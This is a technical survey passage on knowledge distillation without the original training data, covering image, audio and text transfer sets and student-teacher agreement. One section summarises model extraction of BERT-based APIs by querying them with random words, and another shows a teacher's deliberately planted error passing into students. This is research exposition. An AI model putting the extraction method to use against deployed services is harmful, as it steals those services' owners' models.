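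*What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) measures balance by the entropy of the teacher's predicted classes, divided by its maximum. The result is 0 if every image falls in one class and 1 if all classes get equal shares. For the unbalanced CIFAR-10 sets above, it is 0.002 for noise, 0.61 for house numbers and 0.69 for Clevr. Clevr covers the classes more evenly than house numbers do, yet its student was less accurate. In Frank and Davis's own test with 20,000 real CIFAR-10 images, student accuracy was 91.85% with an uneven set and 93.12% with a balanced one, so moderate imbalance lowers accuracy only slightly when the images are good.

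### Gaussian noise in the teacher's hidden layers

Part of the trouble with noise is inside the teacher, according to Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*. A batch-normalization layer transforms each activation h into

γ · (h − m)/√(v + ε) + β,

where m and v are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If noise produces activations with a different mean and variance, the stored values no longer center and scale them properly. The error then passes to the next layer.

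Suppose a batch-normalization channel has a stored mean of 4 and a stored variance of 4, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and four noise images produce activations of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The layer subtracts 4 and divides by 2, giving −1.75, −1.75, −1.25 and −1.25. A ReLU then turns all four values into zero, so the channel no longer distinguishes the images. Raikwar and Mishra found that most units in a late layer of their teacher had average activations close to zero on noise. This would also help explain why a teacher puts nearly all noise images in one class.

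They fix this by replacing m and v with the mean and variance of the current batch, leaving all the learned weights unchanged. In the example these are 1 and 0.25, so the layer's outputs become −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the ReLU preserves a difference between the images. The learned γ and β give the activations roughly the spread that the next layer's weights were trained to handle.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 teacher that scored 93.29%. They also included "dead leaves", random images of overlapping, single-colored shapes.

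| Training inputs | Teacher's statistics | ResNet-34 student | ResNet-18 student | MobileNetV2 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | Stored | 92.74% | 92.44% | 90.57% |
| Gaussian noise | Stored | 13.18% | 13.49% | 12.43% |
| Gaussian noise | Current batch | 87.11% | 85.98% | 82.47% |
| Dead leaves | Stored | 42.45% | 37.04% | 31.53% |
| Dead leaves | Current batch | 89.7% | 89.4% | 86.94% |

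With noise, the remedy raised accuracy by at least 70 points. On harder tasks, it raised accuracy from 1.2% to 65.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.1% for distillation on real images, and from 0.9% to 54.16% on Food101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, compared with 67.6%. These students learned far more from noise than Nayak and colleagues' students did, even though nobody had sorted the noise by class. Dead leaves images did better still, especially with the stored statistics, presumably because their edges and flat areas already activate the early layers more like photographs do.

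With this remedy, the teacher's output for an image depends on the other images in the batch, so the student imitates a modified teacher. The remedy also requires switching the teacher's layers to batch statistics, which a customer with black-box access can't do. It doesn't help if the teacher has no batch normalization.

The student also stores statistics computed from noise, which leaves it near chance on real images. To work, it needs either fairly large batches of test images or new stored statistics. Raikwar and Mishra computed new statistics from 20 batches of 16 real images. These images needed no labels, but needing them means the method isn't entirely data-free once the student is in use.

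### Photographs recombined from patches

Unrelated photographs tend to resemble the training data more in their details than as whole pictures. Fur, for example, looks much the same on many animals. Fang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Mosaicking to Distill*, therefore kept the small patches of unrelated photographs and changed their arrangement. This brings back a generator, which they train on three objectives:

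- A discriminator compares small patches of the generated images with patches of the unrelated photographs, and the generator learns to make the two indistinguishable.
- The teacher should classify each whole image confidently.
- The student and teacher should disagree about the image, as in zero-shot knowledge transfer.

The student trains on the resulting images to match the teacher. The next table is for a ResNet-34 teacher that scored 78.05% on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 student that reached 77.87% when distilled on the real data. Fang and colleagues used only the images from ImageNet and Places365 (a collection of scene photographs) that the teacher was least certain about, to avoid ones that show CIFAR-100's classes.

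| Unrelated images | Used as they are | Balanced by resampling | Recombined from patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.55% | 68.54% | 77.01% |
| ImageNet | 50.89% | 41.74% | 75.81% |
| Places365 | 43.49% | 28.16% | 74.70% |
| House numbers | 31.55% | 26.93% | 47.18% |

In the middle column, balancing lowered accuracy every time, which seems to contradict Nayak and colleagues. But Nayak and colleagues added new images, whereas Fang and colleagues resampled the few images in each set's rare classes, which gave the student no new examples of those classes. Fang and colleagues suspected that most of the repeated images were outliers that the teacher had misclassified, and that the student overfitted to them.

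With a smaller student, they also varied the size of the patches that the discriminator judged. Accuracy with Places365 was highest for 8-by-8 patches (56.70%), lower for single pixels, which convey only color (46.44%), and lowest for whole 32-by-32 images (40.29%). When the discriminator judged whole images, the generator reproduced the overall forms of the source pictures, and with CIFAR-10 as the source it produced apples that looked like cars.

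Unrelated photographs are evidently useful in large part because of their local features, which the teacher can guide the generator in arranging. In further support of this, accuracy rose from 43.49% to 54.08% when students trained on the unmodified Places365 pictures also matched the teacher's intermediate activations. Images of house numbers still worked poorly after recombination, probably because they contain few of the textures found in photographs of animals, plants and landscapes.

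### What decides whether a transfer set works

For a linear student, coverage has an exact meaning. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* proves that a linear classifier trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, ends at

w = w₀ + P(w* − w₀).

Here w* is the teacher's weight vector, w₀ is the student's initial weight vector, and P projects onto the directions in the transfer set. As *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) points out, the student's weights never change in any other direction.

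Suppose the teacher's weights are (2, 3), the student's weights start at (0, 1), and every training input lies along the first axis, such as (1, 0) and (5, 0). The student's weights end at (2, 1). The student matches the teacher on every training input, but on (1, 1) it outputs 3 and the teacher outputs 5. Adding one input such as (1, 4) is enough for the student to reach (2, 3).

Random noise inputs soon span every direction in the input space, so they make an excellent transfer set for a linear model. In a deep network, later layers receive activations rather than pixels, and noise images that differ in every pixel can still produce almost the same activations. This would explain why noise works poorly with photographs unless the method is heavily adapted. When there are too few inputs to span every direction, the choice of directions matters. In an experiment with 20 inputs in 1,000 dimensions,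 *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that students made fewer errors when the data were better aligned with the teacher's weights.

Frank and Davis compare distillation to sampling a signal, which can't be reconstructed from too few samples. They distilled ResNet-50 teachers using 50,000 images of each kind, chosen to represent the teacher's classes as evenly as possible. The "shaders" are short graphics programs that draw varied abstract patterns.

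| Teacher's task | Noise | Dead leaves | Shaders | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (10 kinds of land, from satellites) | 54.55% | 98.05% | 98.45% | 98.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.24% | 92.08% | 94.02% | 95.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.09% | 66.02% | 73.27% | 78.35% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 3.43% | 42.19% | 72.59% | 86.80% |
| Aircraft (100 models) | 1.11% | 40.71% | 69.21% | 89.62% |

The large differences in results between noise and the other artificial images, even after an attempt at balancing, suggest that image-like structure matters. Shaders have texture as well as edges, and their advantage over dead leaves is greatest on pets and aircraft, where classes differ in small details. Students trained on noise learn almost nothing about those two tasks. So a task's difficulty depends on how similar its classes are as well as how many there are.

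More queries help if the new inputs differ in ways that affect the teacher's outputs. Kulkarni and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 student improved from 42.9% accuracy with 5,000 TinyImageNet images to 71.4% with 120,000. But *IDeaL*, which distilled four vision transformers into one, gained little from more noise images. A linear classifier trained on the student's features reached 21.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 1,000 noise images and 22.6% with a million. Just 1,000 dead-leaves images gave 64.7%, and a million gave 66.9%.

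Blending images already in the set can also produce new inputs. When Frank and Davis trained a CIFAR-10 student on 50,000 shader images without distorting or blending them, it reached 31.84% accuracy. Blending pairs of the same images raised this to 92.20%.

The students in these experiments usually shared no weights with their teachers, and many had a different architecture. They could start from random weights because they were trained and tested on the same class outputs, unlike students that train on auxiliary outputs and are then tested on digits. According to Raikwar and Mishra, however, the student in *The Knowledge Within* started as a lower-precision copy of the teacher, with the teacher's batch-normalization parameters copied and frozen, and Gaussian noise worked well with this setup. In the linear formula, such a student starts with w₀ close to w*, so it has much less to learn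 from the transfer set.

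## Heavy augmentation and distillation as function matching, from 2021

Experimenters with some real pictures can also make new inputs by distorting them, and in function matching the distortions can be extreme. Beyer and colleagues found that this works well only if the teacher and student receive exactly the same distorted picture and training lasts far longer than usual.

### The same crop for teacher and student

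Running the teacher once per picture and storing its output takes less compute than running it on every crop the student sees, but the stored soft label may not fit the student's crop. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the teacher gives each class 50%. If the student's crop contains only the dog, the stored label still trains the student to put 50% on "cat". Given the same crop, the teacher might put 95% on "dog".

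Beyer and colleagues compared four designs, first on a dataset with only 1,020 training photographs of flowers.

| Design | Teacher's input | Student's input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher | The whole picture, its center, or 1,000 crops whose outputs are averaged, all processed once in advance | The whole picture or a new random crop |
| Independent crops | A new random crop | A different random crop |
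| Consistent crops | A new random crop | The same crop |
| Function matching | A blend of two cropped pictures | The same blend |

Over 10,000 epochs, function matching reached the highest accuracy, followed by consistent crops. Students with a fixed teacher or independent crops leveled off lower. The fixed-teacher students had the lowest training loss, evidently because they had memorized the teacher's stored outputs for the 1,020 training pictures, which helped little on new pictures.

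### Blended pictures and very long training

The blending method is called mixup. It combines two pictures x and x′ pixel by pixel,

λx + (1 − λ)x′.

In ordinary training, mixup blends the labels in the same proportion as the pictures, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck". In function matching, the student learns to match the teacher's output on the blended picture instead. If the teacher outputs 0.9 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog", those are the student's targets. The mixing proportion λ is uniform between 0 and 1, so both pictures contribute at least a quarter in half of all blends. The student therefore also learns how the teacher responds to images unlike real photographs.

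On ImageNet, the teacher was a double-width ResNet-152 with 83.0% accuracy, which needs roughly ten times as much computation as the ResNet-50 student.

| How the ResNet-50 learned | 90 epochs | 300 epochs | 1,200 epochs | 4,800 epochs | 9,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From true labels | 76.59% | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
| Fixed teacher | 76.45% | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
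| Consistent crops | 78.05% | 80.08% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
| Function matching | 78.00% | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

Over 9,600 epochs, the student trained on about 12 billion distorted pictures. Long training alone doesn't explain the result, since networks trained on true labels or with a fixed teacher eventually got worse. Blending images made no difference at 90 epochs, so its benefit would not have shown up in a short experiment. With a teacher that averaged the logits of two networks, the student reached 82.82% accuracy, a record for a ResNet-50 at the time.

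The flower student needed even longer training, reaching 77.51% accuracy after 1,000 epochs and 96.93% after a million, compared with 97.82% for the teacher. Starting the ImageNet student from pretrained weights added more than two points in short runs, but a student that started from random weights caught up by 1,200 epochs and was slightly ahead at 4,800.

Even if distillation only matches functions, the choice of pictures matters. Beyer and colleagues' pet student reached roughly 30% accuracy when trained on food photographs and 91% when trained on pet pictures. Matching the teacher on food photographs evidently leaves much of the student's behavior on pets undetermined. The pattern was similar with a second teacher, which classified scenes. Pictures of scenes worked best, ImageNet pictures came close, and food photographs did worse.

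### A transfer set cut from one photograph

Asano and Saeed applied function matching to a single photograph. They cut it into tens of thousands of distorted patches, distorted these again during training, and gave the teacher and student identical inputs. The most useful extra distortion was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. A CIFAR-100 student reached 68.69% accuracy with CutMix and 63.50% with mixup.

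In one comparison on CIFAR, the teacher and student were wide ResNets of the same size, and the distillation inputs came from a single 0.27-megabyte picture of jungle animals. The student scored 94.14% on CIFAR-10 and 73.80% on CIFAR-100. Distillation on the full training sets, which are about 145 megabytes each, gave 95.26% and 78.06%.

The ImageNet experiment used a photograph of a busy Japanese street. The teacher, a ResNet-18, scored 69.5%. After 200 epochs, a ResNet-50 student scored 66.2% and a student twice as wide scored 69.0%, although almost none of the thousand classes appear in the photograph. With a better teacher, a ResNet-50, the ResNet-50 student reached only 55.5%.

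The choice of photograph mattered a great deal.

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, after 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30% | 19.50% | 0.1% |
| Distant galaxies | 88.18% | 39.68% | – |
| A bridge | 92.24% | 57.87% | 40.0% |
| A city street | 93.13% | 64.85% | 52.2% |
| Jungle animals | 93.28% | 66.12% | – |

The CIFAR-10 result with noise is close to the 67.4% that Nayak and colleagues got from balanced noise. On ImageNet, noise left the student at chance. Drawing fresh noise at every step didn't help, so a lack of variety was not the problem. Across a larger set of photographs, accuracy rose roughly with compressed file size, a measure of how much detail a picture contains. But noise produces larger compressed files than any photograph and still left the student at chance, so the detail must also have structure like that of photographs.

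Asano and Saeed also write that patches of the street photograph worked better than patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, but the two students had different teachers. With a ResNet-50 teacher in both cases, patches of the 1,000 pictures did better, giving 50.9% against 45.6% for the street photograph after 50 epochs. The same 1,000 pictures gave 62.5% when left whole.

The method also works with sound. A student trained on clips from one five-minute recording recognized 12 spoken keywords with 84.19% accuracy, compared with 95.15% for its teacher.

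Asano and Saeed mapped the CIFAR-10 student's features in two dimensions. The training patches lie close together in the middle and real CIFAR-10 pictures form clusters around them, so the student has to extrapolate to the real pictures. Its confidence is close to the teacher's on the patches, but on real pictures it varies much more widely and is sometimes extremely high. This suggests that the student matches the teacher less closely on the pictures it is meant to classify.

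### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Stanton and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answers as their teachers. In one easy task, the teacher was a small digit classifier that was trained on only 200 images and scored about 85%. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's outputs for hundreds of thousands of handwritten characters, agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it had copied the teacher's mistakes too.

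They could not repeat this on CIFAR-100. In their main comparison of transfer sets, the teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks and the student was a single ResNet-56. The noise images that made every measure worse were uniform random pixels, and they replaced about a fifth of the training images. The out-of-distribution images were of house numbers and did no better. The best transfer set used mixup and gave 86% agreement on test images, compared with 84.5% for crops and flips at the same temperature.

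Agreement between teacher and student was about 86% even when they had the same architecture, both on ImageNet and in classifying film reviews. Doubling a student's depth added only two or three points, so the student's size was not the main obstacle.

Stanton and colleagues then checked agreement on the training inputs. It was nearly perfect with crops and flips, but fell to between 80% and 90% when they added rotations, vertical flips or color changes. With all three, a student with the teacher's architecture agreed with the teacher on only 60% of its training inputs. Yet these heavy distortions also gave better agreement on test images than several milder ones, so the added variety more than made up for the poorer fit.

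To find out why the fit was so poor, they distilled a ResNet-20 into another ResNet-20. They removed batch normalization, because its stored statistics can make two networks with identical weights behave differently. Agreement on the training pictures was 78.95% after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. A perfect solution certainly existed, namely the teacher's own weights, so they moved the student's starting point toward it:

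starting weights = k · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − k) · (random weights).

With k at 0.25 or less, training settled on a poor solution, but at k = 0.375 the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. The student can therefore represent the teacher's function, but gradient descent doesn't find it from a distant start. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no measurable difference, with 77.1% agreement on test images compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights.

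Beyer and colleagues also suspected that optimization was the bottleneck, so they trained their students for longer. This may close more of the gap between student and teacher than Stanton and colleagues' experiments suggest, but they report accuracy rather than how often student and teacher agree. Their student for food photographs scored 87.20% and its teacher 86.24%, so the two must have disagreed on some pictures.

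The remaining disagreement is systematic. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the two networks' confidence example by example. Where an image teacher was unsure, its student was usually even less sure. Where a language teacher was already confident, its student was often more confident. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Suppose a linear teacher stops training after learning 90% of a strong pattern and 40% of a weak one. A student trained on its outputs for equally long learns 90% of the teacher's 90%, or 81% of the strong pattern, and 40% of its 40%, or 16% of the weak one. The student therefore relies even more on the strong pattern relative to the weak one. If the weak pattern is mostly noise, this deviation can make the student more accurate than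 its teacher.

### Better accuracy without the teacher's knowledge

If a student that copies its teacher imperfectly can be more accurate than the teacher, the improvement may not come from the teacher's knowledge. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) tested this with more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text. All the students trained on both the teacher's output, with a weight w of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the true labels, with a weight of 1 − w.

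One control was a network trained on labels alone. The other, called random control distillation, replaced the teacher's output with the same probability for every class. This is equivalent to label smoothing, a standard technique that makes networks less confident. Despite its name, the control involves no randomly initialized teacher.

The table shows the best result over the three weights for one teacher per task. "Uniform" is the control with equal probabilities.

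| Task | Accuracy: labels / distilled / uniform | Agreement with teacher: labels / distilled / uniform |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.2 / 95.4 / 95.7% | 95.5 / 95.8 / 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet, heavily augmented | 64.0 / 64.4 / 65.7% | 80.4 / 86.4 / 80.5% |
| Spoken commands | 87.0 / 88.7 / 89.2% | 85.6 / 88.6 / 87.5% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 57.4 / 58.3 / 57.8% | 75.4 / 81.8 / 75.8% |
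| ImageNet, smaller student | 68.0 / 70.3 / 68.4% | 73.6 / 76.5 / 74.1% |

On the first three tasks, the uniform target improved accuracy more than the teacher. On TinyImageNet, agreement rose by six points, so distillation clearly copied something, but this did not account for the gain in accuracy. On Shakespeare and ImageNet, the teacher helped more than the uniform target.

The added agreement was concentrated on the teacher's mistakes. On Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where it was right. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a control already agrees with the teacher more often where the teacher is right, which leaves less room for improvement. For example, if the control matches 95% of the teacher's correct answers and half of its mistakes, a perfect copy can add only 5 points on the correct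 answers but 50 on the mistakes. The finding therefore shows that students inherit errors, but not that distillation favors errors over correct answers.

The loss function can lead a student to inherit the teacher's error even when the student also sees the true label. At temperature 1, the loss is lowest when the student gives each wrong class w times the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 to a wrong class and 0.4 to the right one. With w = 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student gives 0.54 to the wrong class and 0.46 to the right one, which repeats the mistake. With w = 0.5, those probabilities become 0.30 and 0.70, which corrects it.

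Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained a small language model on Shakespeare with a deliberate error, changing every "the" to "tha". They used this model as the teacher for students whose own training text was unchanged, then counted the models' completions of "th".

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Student without a teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, w = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
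| Distilled, w = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, w = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

With a low weight on the teacher, the error did not transfer at all. With a high weight, it transferred almost completely.

These experiments mostly measure what distillation adds when the student already has the teacher's training data and its labels. Several of the image teachers fitted that data almost perfectly, so their soft labels were nearly the same as the true labels. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that distillation helped much more when the student had less data than the teacher. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a network trained on labels scored 35.4%. Label smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. With all of the data, distillation added only 2.1 points.

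Unrelated pictures are the extreme case, because they have no true labels. A student trained on food photographs with equal probabilities as targets would learn only to give every pet breed the same probability. Smoothing therefore can't explain how Beyer and colleagues' student learned to recognize 30% of pets, or how Asano and Saeed's learned a thousand classes from a single picture of a street.

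### What it means to copy a function

Those students learned what they know about the classes from the teacher, but they don't necessarily give the same answers as it does. Asano and Saeed's best ImageNet student scored 69.0% and its teacher scored 69.5%. Two classifiers with those scores could agree on as few as 38.5% of pictures.

High agreement can mislead in the opposite direction, as Stanton and colleagues showed with students of a different teacher. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, if a control makes them less often. By this test, the student that wrote "tha" copied part of its teacher's function, regardless of its overall accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a student's score should not be the default evidence that distillation has succeeded, because a student can keep the score and lose other properties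 that matter for its intended use. A student can also pick up a habit from its teacher that doesn't show in the score because no benchmark tests for it.

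## Text models taught on nonsense and on their teacher's own text, from 2019

An experimenter can change a picture slightly, for example by brightening it, but can't do the same to a word. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Gradient descent can compute a useful change to that vector, but the result almost never matches another token's embedding. Suppose the embeddings of "good" and "fine" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a gradient step moves "good" to (0.9, 0.1). No token has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest one gives "good" again, which undoes the step.

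This rules out the usual forms of model inversion and generator training, which rely on small changes to the input. Querying the teacher on ready-made inputs still works, and random words have worked much better as a transfer set for text models than noise has for photo classifiers.

### Random words as queries

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied models built on BERT, a transformer that had learned to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. To adapt BERT to a task, developers add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole network on labeled examples. In the main experiments, teacher and student both started from the public weights of BERT-large, but the student's fine-tuning data consisted only of made-up queries and the teacher's outputs. The queries depended on the task:

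- For SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, they drew words at random from the 10,000 most common in a collection of Wikipedia articles.
- For MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, they made the first sentence in the same way. The second was a copy with three words replaced at random.
- For SQuAD, which asks for the answer to a question about a paragraph, they drew the paragraph's words according to their frequency in Wikipedia. The question was 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, with a word such as "what" in front and a question mark at the end.

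A second set of students received sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the second sentences and questions still made by these rules. Each student got as many queries as the teacher had training examples. SQuAD scores are F1, which measures how much the words of two answers overlap.

| Task | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text | Agreement with teacher: random / Wikipedia |
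|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 92.8 / 94.9% |
| MNLI | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 80.4 / 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 / 86.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 76.1% | Failed to converge | 66.8% | – / 72.5% |

With ten times as many random queries, the SQuAD score rose to 85.8, while SST-2 accuracy stayed at 90.1%. Using hard labels lowered the Wikipedia students' scores by less than one point on each of the three classification tasks.

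The rules for forming queries mattered a lot, for the same reason that balance matters with images. When Krishna and colleagues drew the two MNLI sentences independently, the teacher almost never answered "implies", and the student reached 54.6%. When the second sentence was a shuffled copy of the first, the teacher usually answered "implies", and the student reached 66.6%. Replacing three words gave a mixture of answers and 78.1%. (These random words came from MNLI's own vocabulary, which helped slightly.)

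### What pretraining contributed

A BERT student has already been pretrained on a large amount of text, so the queries mainly have to teach it the task. To measure how much this pretraining helped, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a small question-answering network without it, on the BERT teacher's answers. QANet scored 79.5 with real SQuAD questions, so it could learn the task, but it scored only 55.9 with random words and 58.9 with Wikipedia text. These students still had ready-made word vectors, and without them the score with random words was 43.2.

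The student's starting model also mattered among pretrained students. BERT-base is a smaller version of BERT-large, with its own pretrained weights.

| Teacher's starting model | Student's starting model | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

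All of these students trained on Wikipedia queries. The BERT-base student learned more from the BERT-base teacher than from the larger one, which suggests that matching the student to the teacher helps. But the matched pairs shared both architecture and initial weights, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A match wasn't necessary, either. XLNet-large, a different and stronger pretrained model, scored 80.9 on SQuAD after training on a BERT-large teacher's answers to random words, compared with 79.1 for the BERT-large student.

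The students learned surprisingly little of their teachers' behavior on nonsense. Five SQuAD teachers that differed only in their random seeds agreed with each other at an average of 90.4 F1 on real questions but only 41.2 on random ones. A student trained on random queries agreed with its teacher at 78.1 F1 on real questions, which it had never seen, but at only 50.5 on new random queries. A likely explanation is that much of a teacher's response to nonsense is peculiar to that teacher and hard to learn, while the rest reflects behavior that all good models of the task share. In support of this, queries on which the five teachers agreed made better transfer sets than randomly chosen ones.

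### Ways around discrete tokens

Other researchers tried to adapt the image methods to train small students rather than to steal models. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*, optimized embeddings instead of tokens. They start with random vectors, adjust them until the teacher assigns a chosen class, and feed the adjusted vectors to the student, which shares the teacher's embedding layer. On AG News, which has four topics, a four-layer student trained on unoptimized random vectors reached 25.1% accuracy, which is about chance. Optimizing the vectors raised this to 44.2%, and adding the markers that BERT expects at the start and end of an input raised it to 80.3%. Further refinements gave 88.2%, compared with 78.5% for random words and 93.8% for real data.

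These students started with layers copied from the fine-tuned teacher, so their weights already reflected some training on the task. The results with random words depended especially strongly on which layers the students received. The 78.5% is therefore weaker evidence that nonsense works as a transfer set than the results of Krishna and colleagues, whose students started from the public weights.

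Rashid, Lioutas and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing*, trained a generator to produce text on which teacher and student disagree, as in zero-shot knowledge transfer. To let gradients reach the generator, they used the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the choice of a single token with a weighted mixture. A mixture of 0.98 "good" and 0.02 "fine", for example, is nearly a real word, but small changes to the weights still have an effect. The student, about a thirtieth of the teacher's size, reached 85.9% on SST-2 when trained on the generator's text together with Wikipedia sentences, compared with 84.9% on Wikipedia sentences alone and 87.4% on the original training data. Without a constraint keeping its output close to the Wikipedia text, the generator repeated a few common tokens, and the student's accuracy on MNLI fell to 56.3%,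 below the 62.5% it reached with no generator.

*Prompting to Distill* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2, an existing language model, to generate the training text. A second model supplies the opening words and is rewarded when the finished text makes the teacher much more confident than the student. Because this model is trained by reinforcement learning, no gradient has to pass through the words. On IMDb film reviews, a six-layer student scored 86.94% with the generated text and 87.05% with the real reviews. It scored 86.15% with plain Wikipedia text, so generating text this way added less than a point.

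Shuffling the words in GPT-2's texts lowered accuracy on IMDb only to 84.99%, so the choice of words seems to matter much more than their order for judging whether a review is favorable. *Data-Free Distillation of Language Model by Text-to-Text Transfer* (2023) points out that these three methods cover BERT-like networks and mainly classification, so it had to go beyond them to distill models that write text.

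### The teacher's own translations

For models that write, the teacher can produce the training text itself. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this for translation. Ordinary distillation, applied word by word, has the student match the teacher's probabilities for each next word of a human translation. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences,

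L = −Σ_y T(y | x) · log S(y | x),

where x is the source sentence and the sum runs over every possible translation y. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, so nobody can compute this sum. They replaced it with a single term, −log S(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the best translation the teacher can find. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on human translations.
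2. Have it translate every source sentence in the training set, using beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations at each word.
3. Train the student on the teacher's translations as if people had written them.

*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) classifies this as offline hard distillation, meaning that the teacher's text is fixed in advance. The table gives English-to-German results for a student less than half the teacher's size. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and "greedy" means choosing the most probable word each time.

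| | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, sequence-level distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The hard labels worked better than the soft ones, even though a teacher's greedy translation accounted for only 1.3% of its probability on average. The student concentrated on the teacher's preferred translations. Its greedy output received 16.9% of its probability, compared with 0.9% for the student trained on human translations, so it hardly needed beam search. It was also a worse model of human translations, with a perplexity of 22.7 instead of 8.2 (lower is better).

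### A model's samples in place of its training data

In *LLM-QAT*, Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023) compressed the LLaMA language models using training text that the models had written almost entirely themselves. They compressed the models by quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Rounding the numbers harms the model, and quantization-aware training repairs some of the damage by training the rounded network. This training needs text like the original training data, which is often unavailable.

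The original model generates each substitute text from a random first token. It chooses the most probable token for the first three to five steps and then samples, continuing for up to 1,024 tokens. The student, a rounded version of the original model, learns to match the original's full next-token distribution at every position of about 100,000 such texts. Always choosing the most probable token produced repetitive text and worse students.

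The next table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model, with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, scored on eight tests of common-sense reasoning. The last column averages the published results for every test except BoolQ.

| Training text | All eight tests | BoolQ | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rounding only) | 58.9% | 62.4% | 58.4% |
| Wikipedia articles | 58.5% | 45.9% | 60.3% |
| Web pages (C4) | 61.5% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
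| The model's text, most probable tokens | 60.6% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| The model's text, mostly sampled | 63.1% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
| *Original model* | *66.2%* | *76.8%* | *64.7%* |

Liu and colleagues conclude that generated text generalizes better than real text. But nearly all of its advantage over web pages comes from BoolQ, so a safer conclusion is that the two are about equally good, which is still useful to someone without the training data. Training on the sampled tokens as hard labels gave an average of 62.4%, only 0.7 points below soft labels. Like the lower-precision students of image networks, the student began as a degraded copy of its teacher and had little to relearn.

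### On-policy distillation

A student trained on its teacher's text learns to continue only sentences that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, describe how errors then accumulate, because an early mistake leads to a context the student never saw in training.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. For each prompt x, the student samples a response y, and the training step reduces

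Σₜ D( T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where D measures the difference between the two next-token distributions. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the student answers "Sydney, on the coast". At the first position, the teacher's distribution favors "Canberra", so the student learns to make the mistake less often. At the later positions, the teacher's distributions show how it would continue after "Sydney", perhaps with a correction. A set of texts written by the teacher might never contain that situation. The cost is that the teacher must supply probabilities for text it didn't write, so a customer who receives only finished responses can't use this form of the method. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, used it to give a student its teacher's preference for owls.

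### Content and labels from the same model

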